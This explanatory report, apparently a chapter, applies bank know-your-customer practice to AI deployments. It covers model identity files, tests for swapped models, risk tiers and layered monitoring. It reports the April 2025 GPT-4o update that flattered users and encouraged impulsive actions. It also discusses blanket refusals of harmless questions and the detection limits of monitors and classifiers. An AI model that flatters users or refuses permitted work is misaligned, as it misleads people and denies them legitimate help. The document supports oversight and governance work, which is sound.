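If the shop moves the same model to another company's cloud, the same request may get a different answer or a refusal. Google's Vertex platform, for example, adds its own image check and logging rules to some Anthropic models, and the customer cannot configure or appeal these additions. Ansari concludes that customers cannot treat the developer's published safeguards as a full description of what governs their deployment. After a move, the shop should therefore rerun the saved messages, check what the new host logs, and perhaps set new normal rates in the profile.

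The rule fails when an update is silent, because nobody at the shop knows there is anything to enter in the file. The shop can ask for a fixed version and a contract that requires notice of updates. If that notice isn't given, the shop can find out about an update only by testing the model or noticing a change in its behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to flatter its users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

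The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

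OpenAI had reviewed the update before release. Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' misgivings against the good results and launched the update.

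The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt.

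OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference. OpenAI's account gives outsiders no way to check that it keeps these promises.

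A trigger rule alone would not have prevented the episode, since OpenAI did review the change. The Model Spec served as a behaviour profile, but nobody had turned what it says about flattery into a measurement. Asking users whether they like the replies is also a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI was able to reverse the change quickly in large part because it had taken the ordinary precautions of having people watch during the first weekend and keeping the old version.

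### Testing for a swapped or altered model

A customer who gets no notice of a model change can still test the service for one. Ansari found that the hardware to prove cryptographically which model is running already exists, but that the major providers do not offer such proof through the interfaces their customers use. For now, outsiders have to rely on statistical tests.

Most of the recent research is about catching resellers that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. The usual method is to compare the service's replies with the genuine model's. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) showed that this method can miss a swap made partway through a conversation, because the new model picks up some of the first model's style. It can also reject the genuine model, because a model's answers drift in long conversations. When Tian compared answers from long conversations with answers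 from fresh ones, a standard test wrongly rejected all nine models.

Tian's test sends the same conversation to the official model several times, then ranks the suspect reply among the official ones by how closely each resembles the claimed model's usual output. If the provider is honest, the suspect reply is equally likely to take any rank. With four official replies, an honest reply still has a one-in-five chance of ranking last, so the test combines the ranks from several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of substitutions involving two commercial models and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. Checking one of those models cost about $0.45 a session.

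Some resellers may swap the model for only some requests, a practice that *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls mixed routing. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this in models whose weights the auditor can download. The auditor uses their own copy of the model to score how surprising each reply is, adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, such as a provider's settings, and counts the replies that still look odd. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, a test with 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that diverted one request in ten. But the chance was zero in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which is a serious gap because version changes are among the main things due diligence needs to catch.

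An agent's choice of tools can also identify its model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offered models several equally suitable tools and recorded which ones they picked, 50 times in each of 20 situations. The test told apart all 630 pairs of models. Two text-based tests did so too, but they wrongly flagged 67% and 53% of honest providers that had added their own system prompts, compared with 7% for the tool test. The shoe shop would still want to know about those prompts, because a hidden system prompt changes the deployment even when the provider has not swapped the model.

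To detect a change, it is better to compare a service with its own past. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the problem this way, counting new instructions as a change along with fine-tuning and compression. In a method published in December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to a service every hour and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. Almost any alteration to a model shifts these probabilities slightly. At the prices they used, this would cost about $0.14 a year for each service.

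They watched 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. So the 37 remain unconfirmed. The method also works only on services that reveal their probabilities, which were just 23% of those they could reach on a large marketplace, and it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It would still make a good trigger, since the shop's software supplier could rerun the saved messages whenever the probabilities shifted.

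### Who stands behind the product

Criminals like companies because a company can hold a bank account while its real owner stays hidden. The person who ultimately owns or controls a company is its beneficial owner. Since 2018, US banks have had to ask many business customers to name anyone who owns at least 25%, as well as one person in control. A dishonest customer can name a relative instead of the real owner, and the bank may have little to check the answer against. American banks therefore supported a government register of beneficial owners, which would give them another source to check and make companies answerable to the government for the information. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021.

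The reporting requirement did not last for domestic companies. Opponents objected to the paperwork, the steep penalties and the risk to private data, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule*. During the litigation that followed, the Treasury extended the deadlines, and in March 2025 it exempted domestic companies under an interim rule. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the exemption was permanent. FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported. The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. News of FATF's critical evaluation of the United States came less than four months after the announcement.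 Foreign companies that fall under the law must still report their foreign owners, but the florist's bank again relies largely on what the florist tells it about ownership.

AI products can hide the model in the same way. The shoe shop bought its agent from a software firm, which may buy access from a reseller, which may buy it from a cloud company. If a developer announces a fault in one version of its model, the shop cannot tell whether it is affected unless every company in the chain has passed on the model's identity.

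Buyers who use unofficial resellers may know neither the model nor the seller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers of access to leading models, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals whose identity was unclear ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 services at three popular resellers, and 11 failed an identification test, which suggests but does not prove that the resellers had substituted other models. A Gemini model also performed much worse through the resellers, scoring about 37% on medical questions, compared with about 84% through Google's own service.

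The identity file has to list every model a product uses, without a minimum threshold like the one banks apply to ownership. Banks can reasonably ignore small stakes because a 10% shareholder can rarely run a company alone, but a model that answers 10% of a product's requests could cause all of the harm. Outsiders can, however, test a model by sending it questions, whereas no similar test will reveal a company's owner.

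### Registers of models and agents

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national registers of the most capable models. Before deployment, a developer would report things like the model's size, training data, computing power, functions and test results, and how it planned to monitor the model afterwards. It would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Registration would not be a licence, but companies could use only registered models, and a developer that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of its turnover.

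A register like this would help an authority trace a fault to its developer. It would be too slow and too coarse to show what is running on a given day, since the flattering version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn in less than a week. It also couldn't easily hold the instructions and permissions of every shop's agent. It would make more sense to register each model version once and have deployers cite that entry in their own identity files.

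Other proposals would register the agents. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* describes Werbach's tiered scheme, which is modelled on corporate law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would add its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and would give the deployer legal protections in return. This comes close to the identity file, but the listed details do not include the model version. US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

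Estonia went further when its cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register a code for an agent acting on their behalf (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). The government had planned to let companies register agents too, and to allow several per person, but the scheme would now start with one agent per individual. Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its goals (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous*). The code would show whose agent had bought a plane ticket, for example, but if the agent bought the wrong one, investigators would still have to find out which model it was using.

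Engineers have not settled the matter either. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at an internet-standards meeting in San Francisco in November, and asks what it would mean for the people behind the agents. A permanent identifier for a personal agent could also be used to track its owner across websites. Yet a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite found that only 21.9% of organisations treated their agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, the access records alone may not show which of them deleted a file.

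## Risk tiers: how much scrutiny each deployment gets

A company with an identity file for every deployment still has to decide how closely to watch each one. Banks make the same decision about customers by grading their risk.

### How banks grade customers

FATF's standard has three levels of scrutiny. Standard measures are the ordinary checks, like those the florist's bank made. Where the risk is lower, the bank can use simplified measures, such as updating the customer's file less often or checking only payments above a reasonable amount. Where the risk is higher, the bank must use enhanced measures. Staff ask where the money came from, a senior manager approves the relationship, and the bank watches the account more closely. The bank judges the risk from the type of customer, the product, the countries involved and how the customer deals with the bank.

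FATF's first recommendations, from 1990, drew few such distinctions. The current standard, adopted in February 2012 (FATF, 2012), bases the level of scrutiny on risk. CFATF's *Recommendation 1* gives efficient use of resources as one reason. A bank that runs identical checks on everyone spends as much on a pensioner as on an arms dealer. FATF adds that countries' legal and financial systems differ too much for identical measures. A fixed rule also shows criminals what to avoid, as the florist's deposits of just under $10,000 suggest. But a fixed rule is easy to follow and inspect, whereas a bank that grades customers by risk can get the grade wrong.

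Risk factors can go out of date. FATF used to list dealing with a customer remotely as an example of potentially higher risk. In February 2025, it limited this to cases where the bank has no suitable safeguards, because remote banking had become normal in many countries and digital identity checks had improved (FATF, 2025).

### Six factors for a deployment

The grade belongs to the deployment because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, what a frontier AI system can do depends on its context, prompts, tools and connections to other systems. Six factors cover most of what matters:

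| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what harmful work the deployment, as set up, makes possible | Little that a search engine doesn't | The work of a competent professional | Expert work, such as breaking into secure systems |
| Permission to act | Writes text for a person to read | Acts within a cap or after a person approves | Acts alone on money, records or live systems |
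| Reversibility of the worst plausible harm | Quick and cheap to undo | Takes weeks or a lot of money to undo | Permanent |
| Reach: how many people one fault could seriously harm before anyone stops it | Under 100 | 100 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Past behaviour | A year without a serious fault | A serious fault, since explained and fixed | Repeated or unexplained faults |
| Safeguards | Tested, and outside the model's control | Untested, or only instructions to the model | None, or known to fail |

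Adding up the scores for each factor can place a dangerous deployment in a low risk tier. Suppose a company scores each of the six factors from 1 to 3, and a total of 6 to 9 means low risk, 10 to 13 medium, and 14 to 18 high. An assistant that tells nurses at one small clinic how much of a drug to give might score 3 for reversibility, because a wrong dose can kill, and 1 for everything else. Its total of 8 makes it low risk. A chatbot that recommends films and scores 2 on every factor totals 12, which makes it medium risk. The company would then watch the film recommendations more closely than the drug doses. Giving reversibility more weight helps, but each new factor reduces its share of the total again.

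Under a "highest factor decides" rule, the worst single score sets the tier, so the clinic's assistant is high-risk even if its other scores are good. Banks already treat some facts this way. They apply enhanced measures to a foreign politician even when the account is ordinary.

This rule puts too many deployments in the top tier. If each of the six factors independently had a one-in-five chance of scoring high, 74% of deployments would be high-risk, and the grade would be little help in deciding where to look first.

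A workable compromise is to let the highest score among capability, permission and reversibility set a minimum tier. High reach or a bad record then raises the tier by one step. Tested safeguards can cancel a rise for reach, but not one for a bad record. They also can't lower the minimum, which changes only if the company changes the deployment itself. Railway did something like this after the PocketOS deletion, when its 48-hour delay made deletions reversible. Any factor with an unknown score counts as high until someone determines it.

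A deployer that scores its own risk will be tempted to score it low, because it pays for the scrutiny that a higher score brings. It should write down the reason for each score so that an inspector can challenge it.

### Three deployments

The first of three invented deployments is a recipe assistant on a supermarket's website. It picks recipes from a library tested by cooks and adjusts the quantities. The allergy labels come straight from a database. The assistant has millions of users, but its reach, as defined here, is low because the worst plausible harm is a spoiled dinner.

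A government agency's benefits-claims assistant explains the rules, fills in the form and sends it once the claimant approves. Caseworkers decide every claim, so permission scores medium. The reversibility score is debatable, because the agency can backdate a missed payment but cannot undo an eviction. Medium is reasonable only if the agency makes emergency payments within days while it corrects a claim. Reach is high, because if the assistant misread the rule on part-time wages for 300 claimants a day, the error would affect more than 10,000 within five weeks. That raises the tier to high. The caseworkers' checks are a safeguard, but they miss anyone who gives up before sending the form, so staff also phone 50 of those people a week. If tests show that the two checks together catch such faults, the tier drops back to medium.

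The coding agent has production access, so it can change the live systems its customers depend on. It handles 2 million sessions a day. Its capability is medium as set up for ordinary programming, but it acts alone and can permanently destroy data, so its minimum tier is high.

| | Recipe assistant | Benefits-claims assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | Low | Medium | High |
| Daily volume | 50,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations | 2 million sessions |
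| Scheduled review | Yearly | Every three months | Monthly |
| What staff read | 50 conversations a week | 60 conversations a day (2%), plus every complaint | 400 sessions a day, mostly those that delete or overwrite live data |
| Moves up if | It starts inventing recipes, advising on allergies or ordering food with a saved card | It can reject claims, the phone calls or emergency payments stop, or one group of claimants starts giving up much more often | There is no higher tier, so the company restricts or suspends it |
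| Moves down if | It is already in the lowest tier | It only answers general questions and no longer handles claims | A person approves each change to a live system, and staff have shown that they can undo it |

Trigger events, such as a new tool or model version, call for a review in every tier. The scheduled intervals are much shorter than the one- and five-year intervals that European banks will have, because AI products change faster. The numbers are starting points, and a company should adjust them as it learns how often its reviews find anything.

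The sampling rate matters less than which sessions staff read. Suppose the coding agent handles 2 million sessions a day and wrongly destroys data in 20 of them, and that only 10,000 sessions a day contain a command that deletes or overwrites live data. Staff who read 400 sessions a day chosen at random from all 2 million would see a case about once every 250 days. If they chose the 400 from those 10,000, they would see about four cases every five days. At ten minutes a session, either approach would take about nine people. A few of the 400 should still come from the other sessions, in case the agent is doing harm in a way nobody thought to look for.

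A deployment should move up as soon as there is a serious reason, but a clean record is weak grounds for moving it down. In six months, the agency's staff would read about 11,000 conversations with the benefits assistant. If they found no serious faults, and would have recognised any they saw, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,700 conversations (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At 3,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean nearly one serious fault a day. The table therefore bases moves down on a change in what the deployment can do.

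### The tiers in current law

The European Union's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk based on their use, including uses in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying the duties for many of these systems took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for the listed uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and duties for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

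The Act grades general-purpose models separately. Ansari explains that it presumes a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and then imposes extra duties.

California, New York and Illinois grade developers by the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must, among other duties, publish basic facts about it. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York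 first used computing power to decide which developers were large but later copied California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, Davis Polk reports. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| Law | What decides the tier | When duties apply | What the test misses |
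|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Field of use, or the product containing the AI | December 2027 and August 2028 | Dangerous permissions in a field that is not on the list |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training above 10^25 operations | Now | Tools, permissions and computing power used after training |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Since January 2026 | The same, and smaller developers' risks |
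| New York RAISE Act | As in California | From 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | From 1 January 2027; framework and yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California |

The three invented deployments show that these tiers depend little on how a system behaves. In Europe, the benefits assistant would probably be high-risk if it helped to decide who qualifies. The coding agent probably would not be, because programming is not a listed field, although it can do far more damage in a few hours. If the recipe assistant and the coding agent ran on the same frontier model, the American laws would give its developer the same duties for both and give the supermarket none.

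The coding agent could also run on a model below the computing thresholds. Ansari describes four ways to get advanced capability without crossing them: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more computing power when the model answers. A model that can make many attempts or reason for longer might need only 10^24 training operations for an ability that would take 10^26 if it answered in one pass. The American laws make the first method harder by counting fine-tuning, but none of the thresholds includes the computing power a model uses after release.

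The thresholds have advantages, however. A developer can estimate its computing power and revenue before release, and neither depends on anyone's opinion of the model. Ansari considers computing thresholds a useful first screen. The California legislature also expected its definitions to become outdated. AGORA's copy of the law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

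The American laws leave much of the finer grading to developers. A large developer's framework must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have several tiers, and how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report. In effect, the developer chooses its own trigger events. The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or a model evading control. The PocketOS deletion fell far short of this definition. The laws also would not cover a benefits assistant that misled 10,000 claimants, however much money they lost.

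Illinois's rules come closest to KYC, but they treat the developer as the customer. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement, and a privately held one must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. The developer must renew the statement each year, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported facts change. Like European banking law, this combines periodic review with updates triggered by events. New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. But no test in the table moves a deployment to another tier because of what it has done.

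### Simplified measures that banks seldom use

Tiers save effort only if staff do less for low-risk customers, and banks have been reluctant to do that. Under FATF's older text, countries "may decide to allow simplified measures", as CFATF records. FATF's *Public Consultation Document for R1 INR1 INR10 INR15* (2024) proposed changes to give countries, supervisors and banks more confidence in using these measures. FATF revised its text in February 2025, and countries must now allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. According to FATF, banks must consider varying their checks with the risk, and supervisors must take account of a bank's safeguards so that they do not push it into doing too much.

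Each bank has good reason to be reluctant to skip checks. Skipping one on a customer who seems safe saves a few dollars, but if the customer turns out to be a criminal, an examiner will ask why. American regulators have proposed changing that incentive. Under the Federal Reserve's proposal of July 2026, which follows those of other agencies, banks would focus on higher-risk customers, and supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical ones (Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026)). It is too early to know whether banks will trust this enough to check low-risk customers less.

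A company that grades AI deployments would face the same pressure. Nobody would blame a manager for having staff read 5,000 recipe conversations a week instead of 50. At five minutes each, the extra reading would take more than 400 hours a week, nearly as long as reading the coding agent's riskiest sessions. An inspector should therefore check whether the company is wasting review time on low-tier deployments, as well as whether it is reviewing high-tier ones enough.

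### De-risking

De-risking means dropping or refusing a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. In 2013 Barclays told many remittance firms that it would close their accounts, including Dahabshiil, a large firm that sends migrants' money to Somalia. Dahabshiil won a temporary order from a London court to keep its account open.

Charities that work in conflict zones have had similar trouble. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American group, about two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37% of them, while only 6% had lost an account. Counting only closed accounts would therefore miss most of the harm. The survey relied on what the charities reported, so it cannot show how many of the delays were justified.

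The worldwide effect is harder to measure. FATF notes that about 1.4 billion people have no bank account, but many of them lack one because they are poor, live far from a bank or do not trust banks, so the figure does not show how many people the rules have excluded. De-risking can also defeat its own purpose, because a migrant whose remittance firm closes may send cash with a courier instead, which no bank can monitor.

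Cost explains much of this, because enhanced checks on a small charity can cost a bank as much as checks on a profitable company. The same could happen with AI. Suppose top-tier scrutiny costs $600,000 a year. That is less than a tenth of a cent per session for the coding agent, but more than $16 per conversation for a charity whose benefits assistant has 100 conversations a day. Either the charity would close the assistant or its cloud host would drop it, perhaps along with every other benefits assistant. Claimants would then lose a service that may have had nothing wrong with it.

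Blanket refusal is a form of de-risking. Early chatbots sometimes refused harmless questions that looked dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. A benefits assistant configured to refuse anything about fraud would be unable to tell a claimant how to correct an honest mistake on a form. Outsiders know much less about the scale of blanket refusal than about de-risking by banks, because the AI provider holds the record of refusals. Some of the people refused will use an open-weight model instead.

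Regulators can narrow the class they treat as risky. In September 2026, FinCEN renewed an order that requires remittance firms and similar businesses near the south-western US border to report cash transactions below the usual threshold. In Texas and New Mexico, it narrowed the order from whole counties to particular zip codes, according to Morrison Foerster. An AI company could likewise withdraw one tool or add an approval step before dropping a whole category of deployments. It could also count refusals of harmless requests as faults in the behaviour profile, so that refusing to help would not improve a model's grade.

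Customers also need to know what went wrong. On the same day, American regulators confirmed that a bank may tell a customer that an account closure could relate to suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report. The operator of a benefits assistant would need at least that much information from its host to fix a fault or contest a mistake.

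## Ongoing monitoring: how behaviour becomes an alert

A deployment's risk tier determines how closely staff monitor it. Monitoring picks out the few sessions that someone should investigate from the many ordinary ones. It has seven steps: staff or software collect records, compare them with the behaviour profile, flag departures from it, triage the flags, investigate those that remain, record the outcome, and adjust the detector.

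### One alert from start to finish

For each of the shoe shop's roughly 300 daily orders, software logs the conversation, the records the agent opened, any refund, and the versions of the model and instructions in use. Without the versions, nobody could later match a change in behaviour to an entry in the identity file.

Every Monday the software compares the week's refund rate with the range in the behaviour profile, 3% to 5%. If the true rate is still 4%, chance alone will push a week of 2,100 orders above 5% about once in a hundred weeks. A daily check with the same limit would raise too many false alerts, because with 300 orders a day an unchanged agent would exceed it about one day in seven. A daily limit of 8% works better, because an unchanged agent would exceed it less than once a year, but an agent that refunded 15% of orders would exceed it on the first day.

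Tracking more measures also produces more false alerts by chance. A shop that tracks twenty, each as strict as the weekly refund check, will get a false alert about every five weeks. Some entries in the profile need no statistics. For example, the agent should never ask for a card number, so one such request is enough to raise a flag.

In November the refund rate jumps to 15% and the software raises an alert. An analyst triages it, quickly deciding whether it needs an investigation. The refunds cover every kind of shoe, so a faulty batch of boots doesn't explain the jump, and they began on the day the shop uploaded a new returns policy. An investigator reads fifty of the conversations and reruns the shop's saved customer messages with the old policy and the new one. The investigator finds that the agent is giving everybody the 60 days that the new policy reserves for loyalty-card holders.

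The investigator records the cause, the number of orders, the cost and a verdict: a fault in the model, a fault in the set-up, misuse by a customer, an innocent explanation, or "could not tell". If the form has no box for "could not tell", busy staff will tend to file the hard cases as innocent, and the shop will tune its detector on wrong verdicts.

The last step is to adjust the detector. Here the shop might add a rule that checks each late refund against the customer's loyalty status. Making the detector less sensitive is riskier. After a run of false alerts, the easy fix is to raise the threshold, and each small rise looks reasonable on its own. A saved file of past real cases gives some protection, because staff can test the new settings on it and see which cases they would have missed. But the file holds only faults that somebody noticed, so staff also have to read some unflagged sessions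 to learn what the detector misses.

### Who holds the information

The shop can see its own refunds and little else. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort what there is to know about a deployed model into three kinds:

- Integration and usage information covers which applications use a model, in which industries and places, and how much. The companies that host models usually have it.
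- Application usage information covers what happens when people use a particular product. The application's developer usually has it. The host processes the same data, but its customers often expect it not to look.
- Impact and incident information covers what happened to people afterwards. It comes from incident reports, surveys of affected groups, and indicators such as employment rates, so no single company has it.

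Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three. One reason to do so is that the rate of harm can't be calculated from an incident database alone, which lacks the number of uses, or from a host's usage figures alone, which lack the harms. Ten reports of deleted files in a month would be alarming for an agent that ran a thousand sessions, but much less so for one that ran a hundred million.

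They suggest that governments start by asking for a few simple figures, and they give a drawback for most of them. Total usage shows how fast a model is spreading, but it is a coarse measure, and a survey might work as well. Usage by sector could reveal that a critical industry depends too heavily on one model, but it could also show competitors gaps in the market. Data on how far applications let a model use tools, such as a web browser, helps to show how much it could do on its own. As a precedent, payment companies in Britain send aggregated data to the Office for National Statistics. If reporting is voluntary, the companies on the best terms with the government may supply the most data, which would bias the results.

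Little of this linking happens yet. Ziosi and colleagues found that disclosure was limited overall, though developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had released high-level, anonymised usage statistics. Companies are inconsistent in their use of practices such as activity logs and user feedback channels, and rarely standardise them.

### Eight sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
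|---|---|---|
| Usage summaries | What people use the model for, and how that shifts | Single events; what happened after the session |
| Automatic classifiers | Known kinds of trouble, in every session | Kinds that nobody trained them to find |
| Sampled transcripts | Surprises, and the classifiers' misses | Faults too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Tests repeated on the live model | Changes in its answers to the same questions | Situations outside the test set |
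| Automated audits | Conduct in long, invented situations, including dangerous ones | How often such situations really arise |
| Tool-use logs | What an agent did, and when | Its reasons; harm done through words |
| Complaints | Harm that left no trace in the log | People who do not notice the harm or do not complain |
| Outside incident databases | Faults that other deployers have met | The number of uses; often the exact model and set-up |

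The tool-use log is the best place to start monitoring an agent. It is compact, it records actions rather than descriptions of them, and the company can search it with a simple rule. If a chatbot only talks, the company has to examine its conversations, and developers have built tools that let staff do this without reading each one.

Anthropic described one of these, Clio, in December 2024. A model records a few features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and the model then writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Staff see only groups that contain enough different accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers, and found that they had wrongly flagged job seekers who uploaded their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and had missed some harmful content when Claude was translating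 it. The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding anything that happened to only a few people. This is an important limitation for due diligence, because the worst faults may be that rare.

Classifiers can cover every session, but they need a definition of trouble that people can apply consistently. A deleted database is much easier to classify than a bad reply to someone who may be suicidal. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It warned that because such events are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot. When several clinicians graded the same replies from its models, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. The results of a detector trained on expert judgments like these cannot be more certain than the judgments themselves.

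Automated audits use one model to test another. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditing model plays the users and simulates the results of tools, while a second model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting scenarios. An audit like this can test an agent on a fake production database a thousand times in a night, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's real users have access to a real one.

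Developers now combine these methods in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. The first layer is activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model while it works. Running a probe usually needs little compute. Next come a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will independently evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). The protocols cover conflicts of interest and publication, two weaknesses of earlier audits. However, a monitoring system is easiest to build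 for a company's own traffic, because its staff have less claim to privacy at work than its customers have at home.

### Ten bad sessions in two million

Monitoring needs layers because, when bad sessions are rare, most of the sessions a single detector flags are harmless. The coding agent, which is in the top risk tier, runs 2 million sessions a day. Suppose this time that 10 of them are seriously bad. A detector that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones will catch 9 of the 10, but it will also flag about 10,000 of the 1,999,990 harmless sessions.

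Only about one alert in 1,100 is real. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, the work of more than 220 people. Each reader would see a real case about once every five weeks and would soon stop expecting one.

A second stage could then filter these alerts, perhaps using a stronger model that reads each flagged session in full. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true and 100 false alerts remain. Reading those would take 18 hours of staff time, which is work for two or three people. Even if each alert needed a full hour, fifteen people could manage it.

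| Method | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 9 | 10,000 | 1,670 hours |
| First detector, then a second stage | 8 | 100 | 18 hours |
| First detector, run only on sessions that delete or overwrite live data | 9 | 50 | 10 hours |

The method in the last row needs no second model. It runs the detector only on the 10,000 sessions a day that contain such a command. If all ten bad sessions are among them, bad sessions are 200 times as common there as in the full traffic, and about one in seven of the same detector's alerts is real. Like targeted reading, this method misses any harm in the other sessions.

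The 1% in the second row is the assumption most likely to fail. The second stage reviews only sessions that the first stage flagged, including 10,000 harmless ones. If it is a similar model reading the same text, it will wrongly flag many of these too. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions might wrongly flag 20% of these, which would leave 2,000 false alerts and about 335 hours of reading. Developers should therefore measure the second stage on sessions that the first has flagged. It also helps to give the second stage different evidence, such as the state of the customer's files after the session.

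In this example, the two filtering stages together also miss about two bad sessions a day, or nearly 700 a year. Loosening the first stage would catch some of them but produce many more false alerts. Raising a detector's catch rate from 90% to 99% finds roughly one more bad session a day, whereas cutting its false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.05% spares staff 9,000 alerts.

A rate of 0.05% is attainable, at least for narrow targets. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers described a system in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of live traffic, but it screened for attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction, which have a fairly distinctive vocabulary. A coding agent's mistakes can be harder to detect, because the agent uses the same commands to delete the wrong folder as the right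 one.

### False alerts in banks

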